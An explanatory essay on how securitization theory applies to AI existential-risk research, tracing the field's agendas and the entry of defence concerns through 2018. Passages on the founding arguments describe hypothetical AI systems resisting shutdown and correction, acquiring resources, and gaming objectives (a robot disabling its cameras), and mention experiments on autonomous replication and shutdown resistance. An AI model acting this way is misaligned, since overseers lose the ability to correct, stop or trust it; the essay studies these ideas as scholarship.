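# How securitization has changed the agenda of AI existential risk research

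## What does it mean to say that AI risk has been securitized?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, such as people using AI to build biological weapons or states going to war over AI. The route most distinctive of AI is loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses the term more broadly, to cover the loss of people's ability to "reliably direct,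 modify, or shut down a model". That could in principle happen with a single system and end the same day.

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them first came to the subject because of existential risk. Roughly a thousand people worked full time at the field's dedicated organisations in 2025, including government institutes. Some test models for dangerous abilities, some study how models work inside, and others write policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) surveys what researchers know, and more than 100 independent experts guided its writing, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, lists the report's three categories of risk: malicious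 use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as disruption to jobs. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm data may leave people exposed. Because the evidence is so incomplete, researchers have to rely partly on judgement when they choose which danger to study first.

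AI risk has been securitized, in the original sense of the term, if somebody has presented AI as a threat to survival, an audience has agreed, and that agreement has made possible exceptional measures that people would not have accepted before. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) notes that the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency now help oversee AI in the United States, but their involvement alone does not show that these conditions have been met.

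### The Copenhagen School's theory

Securitization theory dates from the end of the Cold War, when scholars of security were arguing over whether their subject should stay with armies and war or also include poverty, migration and the environment. Ole Wæver, of Copenhagen's Conflict and Peace Research Institute, objected that if every serious harm is a security matter, the concept covers all of politics. He proposed to study how an issue becomes a security matter. Baele and Thomson, in the textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, trace his answer to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them, as when someone gets married by saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver argued that an official who says "security" similarly moves an issue into a category where the state claims a right to use whatever means it needs.

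In 1998 Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a full theory in the book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The process they describe begins when a person or body, the securitizing actor, makes a securitizing move by presenting something as facing an existential threat, meaning a danger to its survival, and insisting that the danger is urgent. They had in mind political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups, so a company or an association of scientists could qualify as the actor. A general who tells a parliamentary committee that a rival's AI will end the country's independence within five years has made a securitizing move, but an economist who warns that AI will depress wages has not, however grim the forecast.

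The country is then the referent object, the thing under threat that has a claim to survive. The referent object is usually a state, but according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), it can also be an industry, a religious community, an animal species or the climate.

So far the general has only made a request. Securitization occurs only if the audience, here the committee, accepts both the danger and the remedy. Whether it does depends partly on the general's authority, the setting, and what people already associate with the threat. Because a securitizing move can fail, Buzan and his co-authors strictly distinguished it from a completed securitization. Much loose writing on the subject confuses the two.

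The audience grants permission for exceptional measures, meaning steps outside ordinary politics or, in a scientific field, outside ordinary research practice. Governments may classify documents, take emergency powers, or settle in closed meetings what they would otherwise debate. The 1998 authors were not entirely consistent about whether such measures must follow. In a passage that Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) quote in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the literature, the threat need only resonate enough that emergency measures could be justified. Yet on the environment, they treated the absence of emergency measures as a sign of failure, as von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2013) report in *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?*. On the looser reading, one could find securitization of AI wherever officials have agreed with a warning, but evidence that somebody took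 an exceptional step is much harder to dismiss.

The group, which other scholars came to call the Copenhagen School, distrusted securitization. Wæver wrote that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and the 1998 book recommends a return to ordinary debate as the better option in the long run. Some critics reply that some issues, such as climate change, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment. Both sides can use the same description of how securitization happens while disagreeing about whether it is bad.

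### Why securitization does not settle whether a threat is real

In securitization theory, a threat can be securitized whether or not it exists. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka open their review with George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. War followed, but the weapons were not there. Climate change is close to the reverse case. E-IR's *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* calls it an "objective existential threat", Rita Floyd's term for a danger to survival that exists whether or not anyone has realised it, but the 1998 authors judged that attempts to securitize the environment had failed. The scale of a harm is also a poor guide to whether it will be securitized. Critical Legal Thinking observes that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists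 do, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

A historian can show that defence officials talked AI up into a security matter without showing that the danger is invented. The existence of a classified programme also doesn't show that a model can do what the officials fear. Evidence about the danger itself has to come from elsewhere, such as the experiments on autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* brings together. That evidence still matters to the historian, because if the danger has grown, officials may be responding to it, and the danger would then explain some of what might otherwise be attributed to securitization.

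### What later scholars changed

The audience was the weakest part of the original theory. The theory included no way to tell whether an audience had accepted a move, and Wæver himself conceded that "audience" needed a better definition. Thierry Balzacq gave the audience a more active part by describing securitization as an exchange between speaker and listeners, in a context that makes some claims plausible and some speakers credible before anyone speaks. Salter distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations.

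Roe describes how Tony Blair failed to win over the British public before the Iraq war in 2003 but secured the agreement of Parliament, whose consent let him act. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka call a body with that power an "enabling audience". In a research field, enabling audiences could include the officials who write calls for grant proposals and the executives who decide what a laboratory may publish. A warning about AI that persuades either group might change researchers' work even if most researchers are unmoved by it.

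Didier Bigo and others doubted that securitization needs speeches at all. They studied police, border guards and intelligence officers, and the routines and databases they share. Migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking came to look like one problem partly because the same professionals handled them all. Other views of migration, for example as a matter of global injustice, lost ground. Academics often belong to these professional circles and lend them scientific legitimacy. Basaran found that the waiting zones where airports hold arriving passengers are based on ordinary laws, which suggests that a dramatic break with the rules is not a reliable test of securitization. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) discusses securitizations so established in institutions that nobody needs to argue for them any more.

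AI research could change in the same quiet way, through routines such as a clearance requirement in a contract or a standard set of tests that an intelligence agency helped design. But if securitization requires neither a persuaded audience nor an exceptional measure, almost any contact between researchers and a security agency counts, and the theory becomes very hard to refute. A reasonable minimum is to count a routine only if it changed what researchers could do or publish, and if the reason was an enemy or a threat to survival.

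The theory also had a problem with scale. States securitize easily because they can cast one another as the threat, but it is hard to find an audience for claims about the whole world. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced macrosecuritization for cases above the level of the state. In national securitization, the referent object is the state and the threat is usually a rival, whereas in a macrosecuritization of AI the referent object is humanity as a whole. Sears has since argued that great-power rivalry is the main reason macrosecuritization fails, a thesis that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use in their study of American statements about AI.

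Desecuritization returns an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. Hansen finds four forms in the case literature. People may stop describing an issue in security terms while the larger conflict persists, or a different emergency may take its place. The parties may resolve the danger, so that normal debate resumes. Or discussion of the issue may stop, and the people it endangers lose their claim to attention. Resolution and silence can look alike to outsiders. If officials stop talking about losing control of AI, they may have handed the issue to engineers as a routine problem, or they may have dropped it.

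### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

The original securitization theory did not easily accommodate governments that take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, accounted for such cases by distinguishing threats from risks. He argued that politicians who treat a danger as a threat go after the direct causes of harm, while those who treat it as a risk use long-term precaution to address the conditions that make harm possible. Von Lucke and colleagues add that threats are near, existential and often posed by an identifiable enemy, such as the Soviet Union, whereas risks are diffuse, uncertain and further off. People try to eliminate threats or defend against them, but they expect to go on living with risks, so they reduce them and make whatever is exposed to them more resilient.

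In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) looked for both kinds of securitization in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and found risk-oriented securitization that was called "business as usual". Their research group also distinguishes both kinds from ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt the resulting scheme to AI roughly as follows.

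| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What they propose | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs |

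Scholars disagree about whether the middle column counts as securitization. Von Lucke and colleagues treat it as a milder form, with threat and risk at opposite ends of a continuum. Corry considers it distinct, with its own advantages and dangers. The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence that AI has been securitized. Under the broad definition, a government that tests AI models as a precaution has already securitized AI, so the finding is nearly trivial. Corry's narrower definition requires stronger evidence and separates precaution from emergency, and most arguments about AI concern that distinction.

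Calling an issue a "risk" does not show whether it is being treated as a risk or as a security threat. In an example from Von Lucke and colleagues, officials may call a nuclear terror plot a risk, but once they use it to justify Guantánamo or extra-legal killings, they have moved to security. Risk-based framing also has its own faults, and moving an issue from threat to risk does not necessarily give the public more say in it. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) used documents, interviews and workshops to compare climate adaptation in four Dutch, Swedish and Norwegian cities, and in all four they found a technocratic style of management that pushed the wider social questions out of view.

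### One hazard in three framings

Some AI models can read a program's code, find an error that would let an intruder take over the machine, and write a working demonstration of how to exploit it. A maintainer can use the result to repair the program, and a criminal can use it to break in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names Claude Mythos, from the AI company Anthropic, as a system with frontier abilities in cyber offence. The same model can be framed in different ways without any change in its abilities.

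In ordinary politics, the model is a matter of software quality and consumer protection. Legislators would weigh the cost of repairs against the cost of break-ins. They might set deadlines for fixing known flaws, or make vendors liable for the ones they ignore. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that even a duty on developers to report how they train and test their largest models fits within ordinary politics, since the pharmaceutical and aviation industries already follow similar rules. Researchers would study how many false alarms the model raises for each real flaw, what a repair costs, and whether automatic repairs break anything else. They would publish their results and code without needing permission.

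A risk-based framing starts from what might happen as such models improve and spread, without naming a particular enemy. Flaws might come to light faster than the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software can fix them, or a model working on its own might exploit them in ways its operators never intended. Policy would build in margins through tests before release, early access for maintainers, and money for neglected software. Researchers would try to find the level of ability at which defenders fall behind, and measure how often models attempt intrusions that nobody asked for. They would also ask why so much software has these flaws, which is the kind of underlying cause Corry has in mind. They would publish their methods but hold back working attacks until repairs were out. In line with this framing, the Singapore document advises researchers to keep studying and monitoring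 such systems in case they are eventually used to run fully autonomous cyber agents.

The next description adds a hostile state, whose hackers will use a model like this one to attack the power grid and the army's networks, and the nation may have only months to prepare. On that description, a government could justify classifying the test results, limiting access to people with security clearance, and keeping some flaws unrepaired for use against the rival. Researchers would compare how well domestic and foreign models can carry out attacks, work on tracing attacks to their source, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Much of this work would happen in closed facilities. Whether the model might escape its own operators' control would still be a good question, but no longer the urgent one, because the danger now comes from whoever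 runs the rival's model.

In a threat-based framing with humanity as the referent object, the danger would instead be the model itself. The exceptional measure might be an enforced halt to development, and research would focus on containment and on ways to verify that every country had stopped.

Some work fits every framing. A company that fears theft, a regulator worried about the spread of dangerous tools and a defence ministry concerned about a rival will all want to protect a model's weights. One can therefore rarely infer the framing from a single paper or policy. It becomes clear from the combination of where the danger is supposed to come from, whose survival is at stake, and who may see the results.

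### Signs to look for in a research field

Barquet and colleagues look for securitization in what people say, which actors handle the issue, and which policy tools they use. In a research field, one can look more specifically for changes in the referent object, funding, publication rules, the ranking of risks, and who speaks with authority.

A change in the referent object is the easiest sign of securitization to track. Organizations and researchers usually state whose safety concerns them in mission statements, grant calls and paper introductions, so anyone can count how often "humanity" gives way to "the nation" or "our adversaries". It is also the weakest sign, because applicants copy their funders' language.

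Authorised speakers are the people whose judgement settles what the field treats as established. If securitization has occurred, we would expect more former defence and intelligence officials to be running institutes, reviewing proposals and advising legislators, and more claims that outsiders must take on trust because the evidence is secret. The presence of these officials is weak evidence by itself, but it would be stronger if their view regularly prevailed when other researchers disagreed.

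The obvious measure of securitization in research funding is the share that comes from defence and intelligence budgets, or from civilian funders who justify their grants by national security. It matters more whether research topics change when the funding source does, because a defence grant for work that a researcher would have done anyway is poor evidence that the funder influenced the research agenda.

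Researchers already had reasons to withhold work that had nothing to do with enemies, so a restriction on publication is not necessarily a sign of securitization. A scientist may withhold a dangerous recipe out of caution because it is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause or enable harm. Classification, clearance requirements and review by a security agency before publication are stronger signs. To tell the two kinds of restriction apart, it helps to ask who decides, on what stated grounds, and whether the author can appeal.

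The ranking of risks shows in staff, tests and legal thresholds, and public institutes already rank risks differently. The Korea AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), while the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focuses mainly on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The US focus is what one would expect from national securitization, since each of these risks readily suggests a human enemy. But an institute that picked the harms it could measure best might well choose the same risks, so this contrast alone doesn't show whether securitization is the cause.

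If all of these changes followed a securitizing move that the relevant audience had accepted, the case for securitization would be fairly strong. Several findings would count against it. If researchers restricted publication, or turned to cyber and biological testing, before defence bodies took an interest, then those bodies did not start the change. If the same shifts appear in countries or neighbouring fields where security talk is rare, a common cause, such as more capable models, is more likely. Restrictions that tighten when a model's measured ability passes a dangerous threshold, and ease once a safeguard works, look like risk management even when an intelligence agency runs the test. Finally, if the same people are still asking the same questions under a new name, the research agenda has not changed.

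The claim would also be weaker if funders, editors and lawmakers had mostly rejected securitizing moves, which is quite possible. Barquet and colleagues draw on earlier work by Rhinard's group to argue that divided government, settled ideas about danger and established interests can deflect or block securitization. Such failures are easy to miss, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka complain that scholars have mostly picked cases where securitization succeeded. Testing the claim on AI research therefore requires looking for warnings after which no grant or publication rule changed.

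## Was existential risk research a security discourse before defence institutions took an interest?

Existential risk research was already partly a security discourse. By 2017, people worried about existential risk from AI had been describing a threat to humanity's survival for more than a decade, and a securitizing move starts with that kind of description. However, their published research agendas mostly called for better mathematics and engineering, and few people outside their circle accepted the warning. That work is the baseline for judging what changed once defence and intelligence bodies took an interest.

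### The founding arguments

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, recommends a short list of founding texts. The oldest is by I. J. Good, who speculated in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design machines better than itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned such speculation into a warning. Around 2000 he founded the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2008 he published an essay on AI as a factor in global risk. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about existential risks in general in 2002 and about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

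Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container onto the floor, it can score best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. This is harmless in a vacuum cleaner, but they argue that a much more capable system can finish almost any task more reliably if it stays switched on and has plenty of information, resources and freedom of action. A system that picks the most effective actions will therefore tend to protect itself and acquire those things, whatever its goal. People who notice a mistake in the goal may then be unable to correct it.

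In this scenario, nobody intends harm, and the danger comes from a designer's error in a very capable machine. There is therefore no rival to deter, and a stronger army would not help.

For years, only a small group worked on existential risk from AI. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and MIRI did much of the early work, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, AI safety became a priority that same year for Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. *AI Development for the Public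 Interest* (2021) still described a nascent community that had workshops at the large AI conferences but no conference of its own.

### What researchers proposed to work on

In January 2015, AI researchers and people concerned about the technology's long-term effects met in Puerto Rico, at a conference that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark. Participants commented on a research priorities document that Russell and colleagues were drafting, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support. Much of the document is about near-term problems, such as unemployment, privacy, and liability for self-driving car crashes. Its technical topics are how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to get the specification right, how to prevent tampering, and how to keep people in control once the system is running. The document then extends these four topics to systems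 that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It proposes work on "containers" for systems that nobody could yet trust, and on "corrigible" systems, which let people switch them off or change them.

Russell and colleagues treated military matters mostly as legal and technical questions. They asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether they might start wars by accident, and whether a ban would be enforceable. They thought cyberattacks involving states were a plausible source of harm, and they cited two programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency, as models of how to build software that is hard to break into. They had no objection to using techniques that the military had paid for, so a later defence grant for the same kind of work would not by itself be a break with the past. But they did not mention a rival country or suggest that anyone should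 win a contest over AI.

The next year, a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley moved the subject closer to ordinary engineering. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined their topic as accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems, and explained it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might

- knock over a vase because that is the quickest route;
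- switch off its own cameras so that it sees no mess;
- throw away something valuable because it cannot keep asking people what they want;
- try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket;
- take habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

Each mistake illustrates a research problem that other machine-learning researchers could start on immediately, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests experiments. The paper says that accidents can be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios such as superintelligence, and that invoking them can make the discussion too speculative. It describes MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "futurist community" and contrasts their philosophical approach with its own.

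"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives deliberate misuse one line, in a list of neighbouring topics. The only source it cites there is a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, and its example of a misuser, in a footnote, is a criminal who trains a hacking system. The list could serve as a baseline for anyone who wants to show that the field's interests later shifted towards hostile states and weapons.

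*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats *Concrete Problems* as the paper that turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda, although Amodei and colleagues did not present it that way. Their acknowledgements suggest that the engineers and the futurists were at least in close contact. They thanked Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk, and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, for comments, and one of them had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, of which Tegmark was president. They may have shared the futurists' motive and still used practical examples, such as a robot knocking over a vase, to convince sceptical colleagues.

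In January 2017, a second conference, at Asilomar in California, produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. One principle opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. This was narrower than the later debate about whether countries should race to build the most capable AI, but the signatories evidently wanted to avoid military competition.

### Comparing the agenda with the grammar of security

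This work plainly contains two elements of the Copenhagen School's account, an existential threat and a referent object, although "humanity" is only an approximate name for the second. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes descendants who may not be biologically human. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now opposes it, argues in Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that most people misunderstand the definition. On Torres's reading, the human species could disappear without an existential catastrophe if suitable successors replaced it. Torres concedes that many people at AI companies do not hold such views or have never heard of them. Research that uses a cleaning robot as its example does not commit anyone to them either. But an audience that agrees to protect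 "humanity" might reasonably want to know who is included.

The published agendas were much less urgent. Russell and colleagues noted that researchers disagreed widely about whether AI would ever surpass people, but argued that a modest investment in safety was justified anyway, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They quoted an earlier panel of the main American AI society, whose members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion" (rapid, sustained self-improvement) but still wanted more research. This is risk-based framing in nearly its original form, since the concept of risk comes from insurance.

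The agendas did not call for exceptional measures either. They called for grants, proofs and experiments. On autonomous weapons, Russell and colleagues asked how to encourage transparency and public debate, nearly the opposite of what one would expect from people seeking emergency powers. Some researchers already worried about information hazards, but neither agenda proposed secrecy as a policy.

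The best counter-evidence is Bostrom's later paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), about the possibility that some new technology will make it easy to destroy civilisation. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, read it as a sign of where uncritical security thinking leads, "namely to pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing". Bostrom's paper came after the period in question and was not only about AI. Even so, he did not need the influence of defence institutions to reach these ideas. The field had reasoned from the start that if the whole future is at stake, even a small reduction in the risk can seem worth a very large sacrifice.

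No outside audience had accepted the threat either. The letter's 8,000 signatures don't show otherwise, because it supported an agenda that included unemployment and driverless cars, so people could sign it without believing that AI might end humanity. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

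Before 2017, the founding arguments were an attempt at macrosecuritization that had not succeeded, and the technical agendas described a risk to manage. If risk-based framing counts as a mild form of securitization, AI safety was arguably a security discourse from the beginning. Under the stricter definition it was not, though others could use its vocabulary to securitize AI.

### "Existential security" and its critics

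Warnings about the survival of civilisation are older than AI. Bertrand Russell, Lewis Mumford and others warned about nuclear weapons after the Second World War. But according to Hobson and Corry, scholars of existential risk used the word "security" for years without examining it, assuming that risks were plain facts and that security was good.

*Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) was the first paper to propose openly that the field adopt a security framework. It concerned human-made threats that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute in Global Policy, the journal that published the paper, includes artificial general intelligence among these threats. Sears argued that they belong under security because security means protecting something from threats to its survival, whether that thing is a state or the species. He found the existing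 frameworks inadequate and was most worried about national security, because applying it to these threats could make them worse. Under his alternative, governments would treat humankind as the referent object and give its survival the priority they now give to the survival of the state.

Sears used the Copenhagen School's theory and knowingly recommended a securitizing move, hoping that political leaders would at last treat extinction as urgent. The case for doing so is fairly strong. States already spend heavily and act quickly when they believe their survival is in danger, and it seems perverse to reserve that effort for threats to a single country.

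Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, the same Corry who distinguished threats from risks, doubted that the logic of security could be extended from states to humanity as a whole. Securitization theory describes a practice that developed inside states, with their sovereignty, secrecy and division of the world into "us" and "them". Nobody governs humanity as a whole, so somebody has to decide what it needs and what may be done in its name. They feared that the most powerful countries and institutions would make those decisions, and that existential security could become "the practices of a global security elite". They pointed out that past rulers had used "humanity" and "civilisation" to exclude people and to justify violence against them. The words also hide that some groups produce far more of the danger than others, while different groups are more exposed to it.

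They also objected that combining security with risk could leave an emergency with no natural limit. An emergency over a specific threat can in principle end when the threat does, but there are always more conditions that could lead to harm, and each could justify emergency action. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp raise a related problem they call "response risk", the chance that experts on existential risk will recommend something that does more harm than good. Their remedies include more democratic judgement about which risks to run.

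Leaving the matter to national governments might be no fairer. Sears had himself warned against the national security frame, and Hobson and Corry credited him with making hidden assumptions explicit. Their disagreement with him is about whether anyone can invoke the urgency of national security without bringing in its institutions. Hobson and Corry gave no example of someone trying this for AI and failing, so their objection is best read as a prediction.

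*Whose Safety?* (2026) is harsher on the question of who counts as humanity. It draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Torres, who trace the field's ideas to a second wave of eugenics, and it argues that this inheritance makes it hard to address anti-Blackness. Where an idea came from is weak evidence of what the people who hold it today want. The paper also objects that AI companies wrote their frameworks for catastrophic risk internally, without democratic deliberation, and this claim is easier to check.

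### How ideas travelled within the field

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how the field works as a community. The research began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed had noticed the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where it seemed tightly knit but well outside the mainstream, and she wanted to know how the money would change it. The team analysed four sites where its members form and pass on their ideas: web forums together with career advising, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

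They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the interests of future generations) and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. To illustrate how someone enters this community, they described an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group to discuss the ethics of AI, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, decides to work on AI risk, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. By then the community has influenced the student's reading, career and research. Its members take their ideas with them into companies, universities and policy organisations.

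Funding attracted people who had not come through the forums. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that some saw this as just another grant. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company in late 2022, but the community kept growing.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and cites it for the claims that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy, and that the community risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. Researchers in the community also told Transformer that working with people they already knew was faster, and some published first on their own forums because journals were too slow.

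The study is less helpful on whether the community's fears are justified. Ahmed has spoken of the "manufactured urgency of AI safety", but showing how a belief spread does not show that it is false. The research also began several years after 2017, by which time the field was much richer, so it is only indirect evidence about the earlier period. It does identify a plausible audience for securitization. Outsiders had mostly rejected the warning, but members of one group accepted it, trusted one another and were moving into influential jobs. A few respected members of such a group could quickly spread a new way of describing the danger, or make it disreputable.

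### The early norm against race talk

Some evidence indicates that talk of winning an AI race was disreputable in the early years. *AI Development for the Public Interest* mentions the field's published work on AI arms races and on research agendas "to avert them". Together with the Asilomar principle, this suggests that researchers who wrote about races mainly wanted to prevent them.

The evidence that members enforced this as a norm is personal testimony. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay urging the United States to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. In an online discussion of it, a member who had joined the community about ten years earlier said they believed that others would have strongly condemned such an essay in 2016 for violating norms of reasoning and cooperation. They added that its author would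 plausibly have lost any invitation to speak at effective altruism conferences the following year.

This is one person's memory, about something that never happened, and the writer invited others to disagree. It is also as much about style as substance. The writer objected to Aschenbrenner's appeals to a small circle of insiders and to his treating a geopolitical outcome as inevitable, but agreed with much of his forecast. The recollection is therefore better evidence of a norm against promoting a race than of a belief that no race was coming.

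Whatever the norm was, it did not stop people who shared these ideas from founding companies that compete to build the technology. Torres argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of the same movement, and says that Sam Altman of OpenAI has credited Yudkowsky with inspiring him and many others to work on artificial general intelligence. Torres also suggests that almost nobody would be discussing such systems without the movement, which is hard to establish given how much money there was to be made. The narrower point is still serious for people who hoped to prevent a race by warning about it. They had to explain how powerful advanced AI would be in order to explain why it would be dangerous, and some of their readers decided to build it.

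## How did defence and intelligence concerns enter the field between 2017 and 2022?

Defence and intelligence concerns entered the field partly through research it chose to do, and partly through people who had careers in both areas. Existential risk researchers held a workshop on hostile uses of AI in February 2017, several months before American officials began to worry about a Chinese lead. The field also influenced government, since a former existential risk researcher ran an intelligence research agency and later led technology policy at the White House. It is much harder to show that either side changed what the other would have done.

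### Washington finds a rival

In July 2017, Harvard's Belfer Center published "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan. They wrote it on behalf of Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the agency that funds research for the American intelligence services. Allen and Chan looked at how governments had managed earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as nuclear power and biotechnology. They proposed that the United States keep its technological lead, support peaceful uses of AI, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. An existential risk researcher could have written the last goal, but the first treats the nation as the referent object.

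On 20 July 2017, the Chinese government released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Less than two months later, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for American legislators, opened with both events. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. It cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race.

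These were securitizing moves with the United States as the referent object and China as the threat. The Pentagon seems to have been receptive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), the National Defense Strategy of January 2018 identified AI as a key technology. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, and the timing of its strategy, six months after China's plan, does not show that the plan caused it.

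Defence specialists outside government were pushing for more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched a task force on AI in March 2018, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as one of its leaders (CNAS, *Transcript*, 2018). The next month, Defense One (2018) published a commentary complaining that the United States still had no AI strategy while China was pursuing its own.

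At least one securitizing move by a leading AI company failed to persuade the intelligence services. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* investigation, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme to build artificial general intelligence. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and that one official concluded the story was a sales pitch.

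### The field studies hostile uses

The field's own interest in malicious actors began earlier that year. On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The 36 listed participants came mostly from universities, AI companies and non-profits. None listed a defence ministry or intelligence agency as an employer, though Paul Scharre of CNAS, a national security think tank, attended.

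*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) came out of it a year later, with some funding from the Future of Life Institute. Eleven of the 26 authors worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, three at OpenAI, and two (Scharre and Gregory Allen) at CNAS. Others came from a security company, a digital rights group and the funder Open Philanthropy. Two of the 26, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which mentioned deliberate misuse in only one line.

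*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued that AI would change attacks in several ways, first by reducing the labour they require. Spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for one particular victim, works better than mass spam but takes much more labour. If software can research the victims and write the messages, criminals no longer have to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well. AI might also make possible attacks that no human team could carry out, such as steering a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, and it might make attacks more precise and harder to trace. The report applied this reasoning to digital security, physical security and what it called political security, where its examples included mass surveillance and faked videos.

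Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- Researchers should take possible misuse into account when they choose their priorities, and warn the people affected when they foresee harm.
- The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security.
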